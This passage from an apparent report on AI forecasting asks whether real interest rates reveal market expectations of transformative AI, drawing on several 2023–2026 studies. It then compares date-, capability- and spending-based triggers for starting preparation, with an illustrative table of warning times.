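The real interest rate r equals ρ + σg, where g is the expected growth rate, σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, including the chance that they will die. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Expecting advanced AI should therefore raise rates whether people think it will go well or badly. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30%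 raises the real rate from 3% to 31%.

At the end of 2022, American real interest rates were 1.6% at both 10 and 30 years. From this, Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely for decades or investors were making an enormous mistake. They argued that share prices are a worse guide because they can't reflect the chance of extinction, and because faster growth could lower them by raising the rate at which investors discount future profits. The academic version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), treats real rates as a way to forecast when the technology will arrive.

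The 10-year real rate has since risen to 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is far below what the rule predicts for explosive growth, and AI may not have caused the rise. The natural rate, which is the real rate investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, has risen about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around major AI releases. They attribute about a fifth of its rise since 2020 to news about government deficits and call the rest a puzzle.

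The surge in AI investment could be raising interest rates through borrowing rather than through beliefs about AGI. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the highest real borrowing costs in over a decade to bond sales by AI companies and governments. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blames governments, because long-term yields barely moved in November when investors began to expect less AI building. But *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that in an earlier AI scare, on 15 October, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points despite bad news on inflation. Both episodes were too short to be strong evidence.

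The most careful evidence contradicts the simple rule. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted AGI sooner. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

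By the simple rule, a fall in interest rates means investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of catastrophe, which is an odd response to faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. The gains may go to rich people who save most of their income and buy bonds. AI may also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, which is the explanation The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours. A paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, by contrast, households save to compete for a share of future AI, and one-year rates climb to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

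Economists therefore disagree about whether a rise or a fall would be the warning. Bond prices seem to respond to AI news, which suggests that investors take it seriously, but a planner cannot do much with such an ambiguous signal. A jump to 10% would be hard to ignore, but by then investors would already be convinced, and they know no more than other outsiders about models that laboratories keep private.

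### Preparing by date, by capability or by spending

A planner can decide in advance to start preparing on a fixed date, when AI passes a set test, or when spending reaches a set level. The next table compares these rules for the illustrative AI milestone. The first planner starts after one year, the second when the public sees a model with ten times today's effective compute, and the third when spending reaches 2.5 times today's level. If everything goes as expected, all three start on the same day.

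| What happens | Milestone arrives (years from now) | Warning by date (years) | Warning by capability (years) | Warning by spending (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spending growth doubles now | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Public sees each model six months late | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast, and public sees models six months late | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
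| Milestone needs five powers of ten | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A date is the easiest rule to write into a law or a budget, but it doesn't respond to news and loses the most warning time in a surge. A spending threshold does best in a surge and is hard for companies to evade, but it misses progress that comes from better algorithms. A capability threshold responds to every cause of progress, but it fails if companies hold models back, and it needs a test that stays meaningful. Soto and colleagues note that AI quickly saturated the early benchmarks, and that a high score does not necessarily mean the model can do the job. As the last row shows, none of the rules helps a planner who has misjudged how far away the milestone is.

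Fixing a threshold beforehand also addresses part of Yudkowsky's argument. Some of his readers suggested choosing a somewhat arbitrary advance and training people to respond to it, as schools do with fire drills. Grace makes the related point that real alarms let people take precautions without defending their own judgement. If a government agreed on a test in advance, people would still argue about whether a model had really passed, but officials could act without being the first to look frightened.

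The fifth row is probably closest to the situation in late 2026, when METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and laboratories were holding back their strongest ones. In that row, a planner who acted on the first sign to appear would have about 13 months. The distances in the example are invented, so the figure is only a guide, but passing new laws, training inspectors and building secure data centres usually take longer. Planners would have to start on those before any of the three signs appeared.
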